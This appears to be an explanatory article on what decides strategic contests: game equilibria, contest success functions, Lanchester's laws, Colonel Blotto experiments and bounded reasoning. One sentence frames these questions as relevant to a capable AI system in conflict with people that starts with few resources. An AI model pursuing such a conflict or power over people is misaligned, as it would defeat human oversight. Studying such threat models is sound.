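# Intelligence, resources and chance in winning strategic contests

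## What it means for intelligence to decide a contest

A strategic contest is a competition in which each side's best action depends on what the other side does, and one side's gain is wholly or largely the other's loss. Chess, poker, election campaigns, price wars between two shops and battles are all examples. A sprint in separate lanes hardly qualifies, because a sprinter runs much the same race whoever is in the next lane. A side can win a strategic contest by thinking better than its opponent, knowing more, having more to spend, or being lucky. People have argued for centuries about how much the thinking matters, and they have often meant different things by the question.

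### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines it as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes, including outcomes that no player intended. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Real contests are often only roughly zero-sum. In *On War*, his treatise of the 1820s, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz saw battle as a case of true "polarity", since one side's victory rules out the other's. He did not think this was true of every decision in a war. Because defending is easier than attacking, both commanders may have good reason to wait.

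Matching pennies is the smallest useful example of a zero-sum game. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even keeps both pennies if they match, and Odd keeps both if they differ.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | Even +1, Odd −1 | Even −1, Odd +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | Even −1, Odd +1 | Even +1, Odd −1 |

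Neither player has a safe fixed choice in matching pennies. If Odd expects Even to show heads, Odd shows tails; if Even expects that, Even shows tails too, and this reasoning can continue indefinitely. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. The game has exactly one, in which each player chooses at random, with equal chances of heads and tails.

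Suppose Odd shows heads with probability q. Even's average gain is then q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, from showing heads and 1 − 2q from showing tails. When q is one half, both are zero, and no amount of thought can improve Even's average. When q is 0.6, Even can gain an average of a fifth of a penny per round by always showing heads, at least until Odd notices and adjusts.

So a player who keeps to the equilibrium of this game breaks even on average against any opponent, however clever or foolish. Better reasoning helps only when the opponent strays from equilibrium and the reasoner can tell how. In laboratory experiments, people switch between heads and tails too often because a long run of heads does not look random to them, and an expert can use this habit to predict their next choice more than half the time.

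### What goes into a result

Poker contains five ingredients that ordinary speech tends to run together.

Chance is the part of an outcome that the players' choices, knowledge and resources don't determine. In poker, it comes from the shuffle. Information is what a player knows about the situation and the opponent, such as the player's own cards, the cards on the table and the opponent's habits. A player who glimpses a rival's hand in a mirror gains a lot of information without reasoning any better. Resources are what a side starts with or can spend, which in poker means chips. A player with many chips can survive a run of bad cards that would eliminate a player with few.

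Playing skill is how well someone performs in one particular contest, whatever the cause. A poker player's skill may come from memorised probabilities, years of practice or a quick mind. Cognitive ability is general reasoning ability, which psychologists measure with tests such as Raven's matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles. It is only one source of playing skill, but it is not specific to any one game. A newcomer to poker with high cognitive ability may still lose to an experienced player whose cognitive ability is average.

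Research on poker helps somewhat to separate these. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, describe an experiment in which DeDonno and Detterman taught one group of people to play better poker and found that it outperformed a group without the lessons. A little teaching presumably improved the pupils' playing skill without changing their general reasoning ability. Other researchers, working with simplified versions of poker, compared real types of player with an imaginary one who knows exactly which cards will come, to estimate how much of a difference in results is due to skill and how much to the cards. The comparison also shows that whether an unknown card counts as information or chance depends on who could have known it. An opponent's hidden card is information because somebody at the table has it, while the next card in the deck is chance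 for everyone.

The factors that decide a contest also affect each other. A strong poker player gets information from how an opponent bets, and a strong commander gets more out of the same army. Clausewitz held that strength at the decisive point of a battle depends on both the absolute size of the army and the skill with which it is used, which makes it hard to credit a victory to one or the other. In arguments about what decides contests, "intelligence" sometimes means cognitive ability and sometimes playing skill, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

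### Three questions in one

How much intelligence matters in a contest can mean its share of variance. A factor's share of variance is the fraction of the differences in results, within a given group of contestants, that goes with differences in that factor. Skill has a large share in a poker league if the better players finish near the top year after year, and a small share if the rankings change greatly every season. The share depends on the group as well as the game, because a factor on which all the contestants are equal cannot explain why some of them win. It also depends on the length of the contest, since luck tends to even out over many rounds. Clausewitz similarly argued that a general with an average mind may hit on the truth by accident, and that unusual courage may sometimes make up for poor judgment, but that average results will reveal the weaker understanding.

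Skill and resources can also be compared through an exchange rate, the amount of extra resources that offsets a given gap in skill and makes the contest even. Chess players have long handicapped the stronger side by removing one of its pieces, which they call giving odds. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and a co-author, says that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, could start without a rook and would probably still beat anyone short of master strength. In war, the Duke of Wellington rated Napoleon's presence on a battlefield as equal to another 40,000 troops, as Hickman (2023) recounts in *Butcher's Bills*. That was one soldier's impression and not a measurement, but it expresses skill as an amount of resources, as an exchange rate should.

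Some gaps in resources cannot be closed by any amount of skill, as a small change to matching pennies shows. If Odd must pay two pennies instead of one when both coins show heads, then in equilibrium each player shows heads two times in five, and Even gains a fifth of a penny per round on average. As long as Even keeps to that mixture, Odd loses the same amount on average with heads as with tails, so no amount of skill can reduce Odd's average loss.

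Clausewitz believed that in war, too, there is a limit to the numerical disadvantage that skill can overcome, though a less exact one. He wrote that superiority in numbers, as it grows, must eventually overpower everything else. Among the battles of modern Europe, he counted only two victories over an enemy at least twice as strong. Frederick the Great won both, at Leuthen with about 30,000 men against 80,000 and at Rossbach with 25,000 against 50,000. Napoleon won at Dresden with 120,000 against 220,000, which is less than double, and lost at Leipzig with 160,000 against 280,000. Clausewitz concluded that even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an army twice the size of his own.

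He chose the examples on his short list himself. He left out the Swedish victory over the Russians at Narva, partly because too little was known about the battle and partly because he hardly regarded the Russians of that time as Europeans. He also meant the rule for armies with similar equipment, organisation and training. Two to one is better read as his rough estimate of the numerical disadvantage the best generals could overcome than as the point where skill stops mattering, and he warned against treating superior numbers as necessary for victory.

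The three questions can have quite different answers in the same game. If ten grandmasters of almost equal skill play a tournament, skill will explain little of the final ranking. Yet any of them could give up a rook at the start of a game against a beginner and still expect to win, so the exchange rate between skill and material is high. A grandmaster with only a king, however, cannot beat the beginner, because a lone king cannot deliver checkmate.

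### Putting a number on playing skill

To compare skill with anything else one needs a scale for it, and the usual one is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo worked out for chess. It is a number estimated from results, such that the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected score between them. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the higher-rated player's expected score is

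expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 0, the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. In a game with draws, the expected score differs from the chance of winning: a player who scores 0.64 on average might win half the games, draw 28 per cent and lose the rest. The 400 in the formula is a convention that sets the size of a point, so that a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent. Every further 100 points multiplies that ratio by about 1.8.

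After each game, a player's new rating equals the old one plus k(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the score the formula predicted, and k is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. If k = 20 and the favourite leads by 100 points, a win adds about 7 points to the favourite's rating and a defeat removes about 13, because a defeat is further from the predicted score. Over many games, the ratings settle near values that predict results reasonably well.

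Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, and only among people who play the same game, directly or through common opponents. A chess rating can't be compared with a poker rating, even if the numbers match. An Elo rating measures playing skill from every source rather than intelligence, so a player who gains 200 points may have become wiser or may just have learned some openings. Chance also affects the spread of ratings. Duersch and colleagues point out that in a game of pure chance every player would perform equally well in the long run, so the spread would shrink towards zero.

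### Who has asked, and why

Soldiers and military writers asked early what decides a contest. The best-known answer is the saying that God is on the side of the big battalions. People credit it to Voltaire or Napoleon, but Hickman traces a version to the Marquise de Sévigné, a French aristocrat and letter-writer, who was commenting on a Polish victory over an Ottoman army at Khotyn. The quotation collection WIST (2025) dates her letter to 22 December 1673 and gives her wording, in which fortune, not God, favours the big battalions. Voltaire held the opposite view, and Nicholas Cronk, writing on OUPblog, quotes a private notebook in which he put God on the side of "the best shots".

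Clausewitz gave the most careful of the early treatments. In his view, war is hard because of friction, the build-up of small troubles that separates real war from war on paper. An army consists of individuals, any of whom can cause a delay. Fog hides the enemy or holds up a report to the general, and rain turns a three-hour march into one of eight hours and leaves the cavalry stuck in heavy ground. Plans go wrong in ways that nobody could have calculated, and he compared war to a gambling game. He argued that this uncertainty calls for a penetrating mind, because a commander has to find the truth when most of the relevant facts are hidden.

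But Clausewitz saw military genius as a harmony of several powers, including quick recognition of the truth, which he called *coup d'œil*, and the resolution to act on it. He remarked that very clever people often lack resolution. Some officers who had shown plenty of it in a junior rank lost it on promotion, when they could see the consequences of a wrong decision more clearly. On this view, a test of reasoning would measure only part of what makes a good general.

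Economists came to the question through games, including one from a detective story, Poe's *The Purloined Letter*. Poe describes a schoolboy who won all the marbles in his school at "even and odd", a guessing game with the same structure as matching pennies. One player hides some marbles and the other guesses whether their number is even or odd. The boy judged how astute his opponent was. A simpleton who had held an even number the first time would switch to odd, so the boy guessed odd. A slightly cleverer opponent would think of switching, decide that it was too obvious and stay with even, so the boy guessed even. He needed to think exactly one step further than the other child, so thinking as deeply as possible would not have helped him.

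When the economist Ariel Rubinstein read the passage, he noticed that the child hiding the marbles can reason about the guesser just as the guesser reasons about the hider, so neither role should carry an advantage. He and Kfir Eliaz had students play for money, and Science News' *The tell-tale anecdote* reports that the guessers won 53 per cent of the time, a small but statistically significant edge. The edge remained when the researchers dropped the labels "guesser" and "misleader" but disappeared when they disguised the game as one of spelling two-letter words, which suggests that people find it easier to match than to mismatch. Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011), in *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, treat the result as an effect of how the game is framed. The experiments compared roles, not players of different ability, so they leave open whether a boy like Poe's could win all the marbles at his school.

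Courts have a more practical reason to ask. Many jurisdictions ban or tightly regulate games of chance, and many tax winnings from them differently, so judges have to decide whether a game such as poker counts as one, usually by asking whether chance predominates. Most recently, people arguing about very capable AI have taken up the question, some of whom reason from chess that a large enough advantage in thinking can make up for a poor starting position. The exchange rate and the unclosable gap matter most to them, because an AI system in conflict with people might well begin with few resources.

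## Formulas that turn strength and effort into a chance of winning

Working out how much skill makes up for a lack of resources requires a rule for combining the two. Economists use a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts or strengths into each side's probability of winning. They have applied such formulas to lobbying, lawsuits, advertising, patent races, sport and war. Military analysts have equations for how fast two armies destroy each other, and game theorists have a model of how to divide forces among several fronts. Much of the disagreement about the value of skill comes from the different ways it enters these models.

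### The ratio form

The most common contest success function depends on the ratio of the two sides' strengths. The economist Gordon Tullock made it standard in the study of lobbying. With skill included, it is

p = (aX)^r / ((aX)^r + (bY)^r)

Here p is the first side's probability of winning, X and Y are the two sides' resources, and a and b are skill multipliers. The products aX and bY are the sides' effective strengths. The exponent r, called the decisiveness of the contest, measures how reliably the stronger side wins.

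Suppose one side is twice as skilled as its opponent but has a third of the resources. Its effective strength is then 2 × 1/3, or two thirds of the opponent's, and its chance of winning depends on r.

| Decisiveness (r) | Chance of winning with 2/3 of the opponent's strength |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 5 | 12% |

The side with fewer resources is the underdog in every row. To make the contest even, it would need to be three times as skilled, whatever the value of r. By construction, doubling skill always has exactly the same effect as doubling resources. Decisiveness, r, affects how much of the variance in results skill and resources explain. When r is small, they explain little, and the results are close to coin tosses.

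The position of the multiplier also matters. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, put it outside the power, making strength aX^r rather than (aX)^r. A side that is "twice as skilled" can then make up for a fourfold shortage of resources when r is 0.5, but only about a 1.4-fold shortage when r is 2. Both versions can describe the same contest equally well, so a skill multiplier means little without knowing which formula it belongs to.

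### Why noise helps the weaker side

Jia and colleagues explain decisiveness in terms of noise. In their model, each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random amount of luck, and the better performance wins. If luck follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare, the model gives the ratio form with r = 1. A side with two thirds of its opponent's strength then wins whenever it has more than one and a half times as much luck as its opponent, which happens 40 per cent of the time.

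If luck varies less from one contest to the next, gaps of that size are rarer and r is higher. As r grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty, however small its advantage. As r falls towards zero, each side's chance approaches one half, whatever their strengths. More variable luck therefore brings the weaker side closer to an even chance but never makes it the favourite.

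Repetition favours the stronger side. A side with a 40 per cent chance of winning each game has a 35 per cent chance of winning a best-of-three match and a 29 per cent chance in a best-of-seven, if the games are independent. An underdog should therefore usually prefer one unpredictable contest to a long series of them.

### Differences instead of ratios

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that success might depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio. His formula is

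p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(Y − X)))

where e is about 2.718 and k measures decisiveness. The Elo formula has the same shape, with ratings in place of resources. The two forms are also closer than they look, because the ratio form becomes the difference form if one replaces each side's strength with its logarithm.

Applied directly to troops or money, however, the two forms give quite different answers.

| Resources | Ratio form, r = 1 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
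|---|---|---|
| 10 against 20 | 33% | 40% |
| 100 against 110 | 48% | 40% |
| 100 against 200 | 33% | 2% |

One of Hirshleifer's two main reasons for wanting an alternative was that, in the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. But a country that surrenders often keeps something, because the victor must expend effort to find and carry off all the spoils. In the difference form, a side that commits nothing against 100 units still has a 2 per cent chance of winning when k is 0.04 and a 12 per cent chance when k is 0.02. These percentages can also represent shares of the prize.

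His other reason was that in war the largest gain seems to come from growing slightly bigger than the enemy. The difference form fits this because its curve is steepest when the sides are equal. In the ratio form, when r is above 1, the curve is steepest before the sides are equal, at 58 per cent of the enemy's strength when r is 2 and 79 per cent when r is 3. When r is 1 or less, each additional unit of strength adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. Hirshleifer cited T. N. Dupuy's curves for fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. These were steepest slightly away from equality, which Dupuy attributed to the greater effectiveness of German units.

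Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio form suits an open battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose their effect. He thought the difference form fits better when the losers have refuges, information is poor and the victors get tired or distracted. The difference form can also explain why one side gives up. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The side that values it more spends about 66, and the other does best to spend nothing and accept a 7 per cent share. The sides are equal in skill and wealth, so the unequal result comes entirely from how much each wants the prize.

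Skill can be a fixed bonus as well as a multiplier. Wellington's remark that Napoleon's presence was worth 40,000 troops is an example of a fixed bonus, because the number doesn't depend on the size of the army. A multiplier of 1.5 would be worth 40,000 men to an army of 80,000, but only 10,000 to an army of 20,000. Lotzin (2013), in *The emperor on the battlefield*, fitted both the ratio form and the difference form to Napoleonic battles.

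### What the formulas assume

In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) worked out which basic assumptions, or axioms, lead to which formula. Some of the axioms are hard to object to. The contestants' chances add up to one, and more effort raises a contestant's own chance and lowers everyone else's. If two contestants swap efforts, they also swap chances. The same rules apply to a contest among only some of the contestants.

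The key axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the outcome between any two contestants depends only on their own efforts. Together, these axioms imply that each contestant has a score that rises with effort, and that the chance of winning is that score divided by the sum of all the scores. The formula for the score depends on one further assumption, with the ratio form following if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the chances unchanged, and the difference form if adding the same amount to everyone's effort does.

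Real contests may not satisfy these axioms. The axiom about swapping efforts excludes differences in skill, although Clark and Riis later derived a version of the ratio form without it. Independence can fail, for example, when a third candidate in an election takes votes mainly from one of the other two. Jia and colleagues mention research suggesting that it fails in many real contests, though this matters less when there are only two sides.

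Researchers also have difficulty telling from data which formula is right. They can rarely observe effort, so they use substitutes such as troop numbers or casualties, which leave out morale and logistics. Effort may also depend on how the contest is going. Basketball coaches often rest their best players once a game is decided, so when Jia fitted these formulas to National Basketball Association results, he left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters. He also left out games after 31 March, when some teams already knew where they would finish. Even with good data, researchers have found it very hard to distinguish the logistic curve of the difference form from a similar curve based on the normal distribution.

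### Lanchester's laws

In 1914, the English engineer Frederick William Lanchester approached the problem by modelling how fast armies lose men. Suppose armies of X and Y soldiers fight, and let a and b now stand for how effectively each soldier in the first and second army, respectively, kills the enemy.

If the battle consists of single combats, the larger army cannot use all its men at once. Equal numbers fight at any moment, so the first army loses b soldiers for every a soldiers that the second loses. When the first army has lost all X of its men, the second has lost aX/b. The second army therefore survives if Y is greater than aX/b, that is, if bY is greater than aX. This is Lanchester's linear law, under which an army's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers. The law also holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, because shots hit more often when the area is more crowded.

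Aimed fire at a distance is different because everyone can shoot at once. The first army loses bY men per unit of time, and the second loses aX. As the armies shrink, aX² falls at the rate 2aX × bY, and bY² falls at the rate 2bY × aX. These rates are equal, so the difference between aX² and bY² stays constant. Whichever side starts with the larger quantity still has soldiers left when the other has none. This is the square law, under which an army's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers.

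A force outnumbered 3 to 1 needs three times the individual effectiveness to be equal under the linear law, but nine times under the square law. The larger force has three times as many people shooting at a third as many targets, so each soldier in the smaller force is in nine times as much danger as each soldier in the larger one. The side from the earlier example, with twice the skill and a third of the numbers, has two thirds of its opponent's strength under the linear law and only two ninths under the square law. It loses either way, but it destroys two thirds of the larger army under the linear law and only about 12 per cent under the square law.

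Lanchester used the square law to show the value of concentrating forces. If 500 soldiers exchange aimed fire with 600 equally good ones, the 500 lose. But if they can fight the 600 in two separate groups of 300, they beat the first group with 400 men left and the second with about 265 left. Under the linear law, they would have only 200 left after the first fight and would lose the second. So although the square law makes it hard for better soldiers to make up for smaller numbers, it also gives a large advantage to a commander who can catch the enemy divided.

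This may help explain Leuthen, where Frederick the Great, by Clausewitz's figures, beat 80,000 men with 30,000. If both entire armies had exchanged aimed fire, his soldiers would, under the square law, have needed to be about seven times as effective as the enemy's. But Frederick attacked one end of the Austrian line, where much of the opposing army could not immediately fight him.

The equations do not include chance, so the side with more strength always wins. Hirshleifer therefore treats them as a case of the ratio form with infinite decisiveness. They also assume that every soldier can fight, or takes a turn, that effectiveness never changes, and that both armies fight until one is gone, without retreating or calling up reserves.

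Some early tests were encouraging. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) describes a study by Engel that found a reasonable match between calculated and actual American casualties on Iwo Jima. Another study, of battles in the Korean War, predicted casualties to within 1 to 13 per cent, but only when the simulated units had to use the same tactics as the real ones. The researchers therefore supplied the commanders' decisions rather than predicting them.

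Later tests mostly contradicted the laws. Johnson (1990), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, concluded that the square law usually failed when checked against historical data. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither law fitted the German offensive of winter 1944–45. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* found no good fit for the 1943 tank battle at Kursk either. Many versions of the equations fitted about equally well, which explains why earlier researchers reached different conclusions about the Ardennes.

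The Dupuy Institute also compared force ratios with casualty ratios in 628 cases and found only a weak relationship. It was much the same in 1600–1900 as in 1904–1991, although Lanchester's argument implies that troop numbers should matter more with modern weapons. These tests concern casualties more than victory, so they do not show that numbers are unimportant, but they give little reason to treat the ninefold requirement as a fact about real armies.

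### Colonel Blotto

In Colonel Blotto, a game that the French mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921, two players each have a fixed budget and secretly divide it among several battlefields. Whoever puts more on a battlefield wins it, and each player tries to win as many as possible. All units of the budget are equally good, so a player can gain an advantage only by having more of them or placing them better.

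Suppose one player has 200 units to divide among eight battlefields and the other has 120. If the stronger player puts 25 on each and the weaker player expects this, the weaker player can put 30 on each of four battlefields and win those four. If the weaker player predictably puts 15 on each, the stronger player can put 25 on each and win all eight. A fixed plan is therefore dangerous for both players, and the equilibrium requires random choices, as in matching pennies.

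In equilibrium, the stronger player puts a random amount between 0 and 50 on every battlefield. The weaker player abandons each battlefield with 40 per cent probability and otherwise also puts a random amount between 0 and 50 on it. Giving up some battlefields lets the weaker player compete on equal terms in the others. It wins half of the 60 per cent it contests, or 30 per cent of the total.

In *Errata* (2010), Roberson corrected part of his 2006 general solution for unequal budgets. Let q be the weaker budget divided by the stronger one, and n the number of battlefields. If q is above 2/n, the weaker side wins an average share of q/2. If q is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, its average share is 2/n − 2/(n²q), which falls faster than q/2 as its budget shrinks. If q is 1/n or less, it wins nothing, assuming ties go to the stronger side. The following results are for eight battlefields and a stronger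 budget of 200.

| Weaker side's budget | Average share of battlefields won |
|---|---|
| 120 | 30% |
| 80 | 20% |
| 40 | 9% |
| 30 | 4% |
| 25 or less | 0% |

In the last row, the stronger side can match its opponent's entire budget on every battlefield, so it doesn't need to guess where the opponent will attack, and no plan can help the weaker side. Adding battlefields can remove this guarantee. A side outspent 5 to 1 wins none of five battlefields, but on average it wins 9 per cent of eight and 10 per cent of ten or more.

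The value of winning a small share of the battlefields depends on what a side needs. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, contrast a contest for a majority with one in which an attacker needs only one success and the defender must protect every target, as in counterterrorism or computer security. A side that won a third of the battlefields would lose an election, but such an attacker would have more than it needed.

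### An experiment with unequal budgets

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, had 128 students at Purdue University play the game with eight boxes as battlefields. One player had 200 tokens and the other had 120. Everyone played 15 rounds in which the player with more tokens in a box always won it, and 15 in which a lottery decided each box, with each player's chance proportional to their tokens in it. The lottery is the ratio form with r = 1, and in its equilibrium both players spread their tokens evenly across the boxes.

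| Rule for each box | Predicted share for the stronger side | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Larger allocation wins | 70% | 71% |
| Lottery | 62.5% | 64% |

Noise helped the weaker side about as much as the theory predicted. Without the lottery, weaker players often left boxes empty, as they should in equilibrium, and both weaker and stronger players rarely put more than 50 tokens on one box.

Individual players followed the theory less closely. In the lottery rounds, fewer than half of their allocations exactly matched the equilibrium amount. In the rounds without a lottery, they tended to repeat themselves, although this makes a player easier to predict. When the stronger players met a randomly chosen opponent each round, they left the amount on a box unchanged 52 per cent of the time. This fell to about 18 per cent when they faced the same opponent throughout, who could learn to exploit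 the habit. Players who strayed from the equilibrium pattern tended to earn less.

The budgets predicted the average results very well even though many players allocated their tokens imperfectly. One likely reason is that Chowdhury and colleagues assigned the roles at random, so players with large and small budgets were about equally good at the game. The experiment therefore measured the advantage of a larger budget, but could not show how much a clever player with 120 tokens would win against a careless one with 200.

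### What skill is allowed to do

In all these models, the value of skill depends on how the modeller defines its effect. If skill multiplies resources, a side with a third of its opponent's resources can always draw level with enough skill. It needs three times its opponent's skill in the ratio form used here and under the linear law, and nine times under the square law. The formulas don't limit the multiplier, so deciding whether such a gap in skill is possible requires evidence.

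If skill only improves how a side allocates its resources, it can help only up to a limit. In a Colonel Blotto game with eight battlefields, a side with a third of its opponent's budget can win at most 17 per cent of the battlefields on average if the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy. If the opponent predictably spreads its budget evenly, the weaker side can win two of the eight (25 per cent).

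Skill can also create new resources, which a game with fixed budgets rules out. *Economics of Conflict* distinguishes models in which the sides fight over a fixed prize from models that include production. Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* separates efficiency in producing from efficiency in fighting, since a side may be good at one and bad at the other. Kovenock and Roberson consider investments such as a new weapons system or command centre, which can add strength on every battlefield at once.

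A side that starts with fewer resources may overtake its opponent if its resources grow faster. Suppose a side begins with a third of its opponent's resources, but increases them by 20 per cent a year while the opponent's grow by 5 per cent. It will have the larger total after nine years, unless the opponent attacks before then.

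## What theory says a better reasoner can gain

Game theory sets firmer limits on what reasoning can achieve than a formula whose skill multiplier the modeller can make as large as they like. Most of these limits depend on the opponent.

### The equilibrium ceiling

In 1928, John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a value, an average result that one side can guarantee itself and the other can stop it from exceeding. The value is zero in matching pennies. In the version where Odd pays double for two heads, it is a fifth of a penny per round to Even. Kellogg's *Decs 452 Week 2 slides*, from a business school course, give an example with a value of minus one twelfth to the first player. By choosing one of two strategies with probability two thirds, the first player can limit its average loss to a twelfth per round. The second player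 can also mix strategies to guarantee an average win of at least that much. Neither player, however clever, can do better than the value unless the other makes a mistake.

Noughts and crosses limits a better reasoner in the same way, though its players don't need to make random choices. The game is a draw with correct play, and most people learn how to force the draw as children. Someone who knows how can always avoid losing, even to a computer that examines every possible continuation.

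In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. Suppose an opponent chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. Always playing paper then wins 40 per cent of rounds and loses 30 per cent, an average gain of a tenth of the stake per round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, an opponent's blunder can give a careful player a forced win without that player taking any risk.

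The limit on what a better reasoner can gain holds only against opponents who can find the equilibrium strategy. Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, and even a world champion makes mistakes that a better player can exploit, as chess engines do.

### Thinking too many steps ahead

The guarantee also applies only to two-player games. With more players, an equilibrium strategy can lose, even if the others are not working together. For example, in a well-known number-guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 67, and a careful player won't guess higher than that. If nobody does, the target can't be above 44. Repeating the argument leads to the game's equilibrium, in which everyone guesses 0.

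In the level-k model, each player reasons a fixed number of steps about what opponents will do. Level-0 players guess at random, so their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to guess at random and so guesses two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player expects guesses of 33 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15.

Suppose that five players are at level 1, four are at level 2 and the tenth has followed the argument all the way to 0. The average guess is about 25 and the target about 17. The four level-2 players win, and the tenth player is further from the target than anyone else. A guess of 18 would have won. The tenth player understood the game but overestimated how far the other nine would reason. In laboratory games, most people also seem to take only a step or two of reasoning at first.

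With only two players, the lower number always wins, so a guess of 0 can't lose. With ten, a good guess requires an accurate idea of how the others think. A player who can reason through ten steps is free to stop after two, so being able to reason further only hurts a player who assumes that everyone else reasons just as far.

### Why shallow reasoners survive

The deepest reasoners need not take over in the long run. *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012) studied evolution using the level-k model and found that, under plausible conditions, lower levels survive alongside higher ones.

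The game of chicken illustrates how this can happen. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or drives straight. The game is not zero-sum, because both lose if they crash. The numbers in this example are payoffs to the driver choosing the row.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2 | 0 |
| **Go straight** | 4 | −1 |

A level-1 driver expects the other to choose at random, so it goes straight, which gives an average of 1.5 against 1 for swerving. A level-2 driver expects this and swerves. When the two meet, the level-1 driver gets 4 and the level-2 driver gets 0, even though the level-2 driver reasons further ahead.

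If nearly everyone is at level 2, level-1 drivers do very well and become more common. As they spread, they meet each other and crash more often. The population settles when two thirds of drivers are at level 1, because both types then earn an average of two thirds of a point. Even a driver who knew the exact proportions could then do no better. If deeper thinking uses up time or energy, the population settles with an even larger share of level-1 drivers.

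### The advantage of being impossible to move

A limited player can also gain because nobody can persuade or threaten it into changing its strategy. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet studied repeated games between a fully rational player and one restricted to a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. For example, the machine might drive straight in every round of chicken. Once the rational player works this out, its best reply is to swerve every time, which gives the machine 4 per round and the rational player 0.

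Gilboa and Samet call this "the tyranny of the weak" and show that in some games the limited player can use it to "blackmail" the rational one. But the advantage comes from being committed, and a clever player can sometimes commit too. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window is as committed as the machine. Unlike the machine, though, the clever player has to convince the opponent that the commitment is real.

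The trick fails when the players have no common interest. Gilboa and Samet also prove that, in a repeated zero-sum game, the rational player can reduce the machine's long-run result to its security level, the most it could guarantee with a single fixed choice. In matching pennies, the machine then loses almost every round.

### How much larger a machine has to be

Gilboa and Samet's rational player has no limits. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991; published in a journal in 1993) found that when both players in a zero-sum game use machines, the larger machine gains a lasting advantage only if it is enormously larger.

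Each state of such a machine specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. In matching pennies, a machine with one state always makes the same choice, while a machine with two states can alternate between heads and tails, or keep its choice after a win and change it after a loss. Each player picks a machine before the game, possibly at random, and the machine then plays an endless series of rounds.

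A large enough machine can beat every machine of a given size. It uses the opponent's moves to identify which machine it is facing, then plays the best reply to each move. Ben-Porath's method requires states for every machine the opponent might use, which comes to about 10²⁴ states against ten-state machines in matching pennies. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) gives a method that needs far fewer states for a game with the same structure. Beating every machine with n states takes about 2ⁿ states, multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly. Makarov also proved that a winning machine can't have many fewer than 2ⁿ. That number is about 1,000 when n is 10 and about 10³⁰ when n is 100, so the requirement soon becomes impossible to meet.

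If the larger machine falls well short of this, the smaller one's owner can defend against it by choosing a random sequence of n moves for the smaller machine to repeat forever. With n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of heads and tails. A rival with a million states starts each repetition in one of them, and its play from any one state does noticeably well against only a small fraction of the sequences. Ben-Porath proved that this fraction shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the larger machine's advantage disappears in the limit even if it has n³ or n¹⁰ states. He notes that Lehrer found much the same for players who remember only a fixed number of recent rounds.

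These results apply to very large machines, so they do not give the odds between a machine with ten states and one with a thousand. Machine size also measures only the memory needed to carry out a plan, which is a small part of intelligence. Ben-Porath assumes that each player can consider every plan its machine could carry out, which leaves out any advantage in finding a good plan. The defence also requires truly random choices, which people find hard to make without help. But by tossing a coin, a player with a modest memory can break even on average in matching pennies against one with a far better memory.

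### When knowing more does harm

A better reasoner will often work out facts that the opponent has missed. A person deciding alone can't lose by learning something for free, since they can ignore it. In a game, though, learning a fact can hurt a player, because the opponent may act differently as a result.

Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* gives an example with two equally likely states of the world. The first player chooses top or bottom, and the second chooses left, middle or right.

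| Does the second player know the state? | What does the first player believe? | First player's choice | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | That the second player does not know | Bottom | 2 |
| Yes | That the second player knows | Top | 1 |
| Yes | That the second player does not know | Bottom | 3 |

When neither player knows the state, the second player does best by playing left. The first player can then safely play bottom, and both get 2. If the second player learns the state, they do best by playing right in one state and middle in the other. If the first player expects this, they do better by playing top, and both get 1. The second player therefore gains a point by learning the state in secret, but loses one if the first player finds out that they know it.

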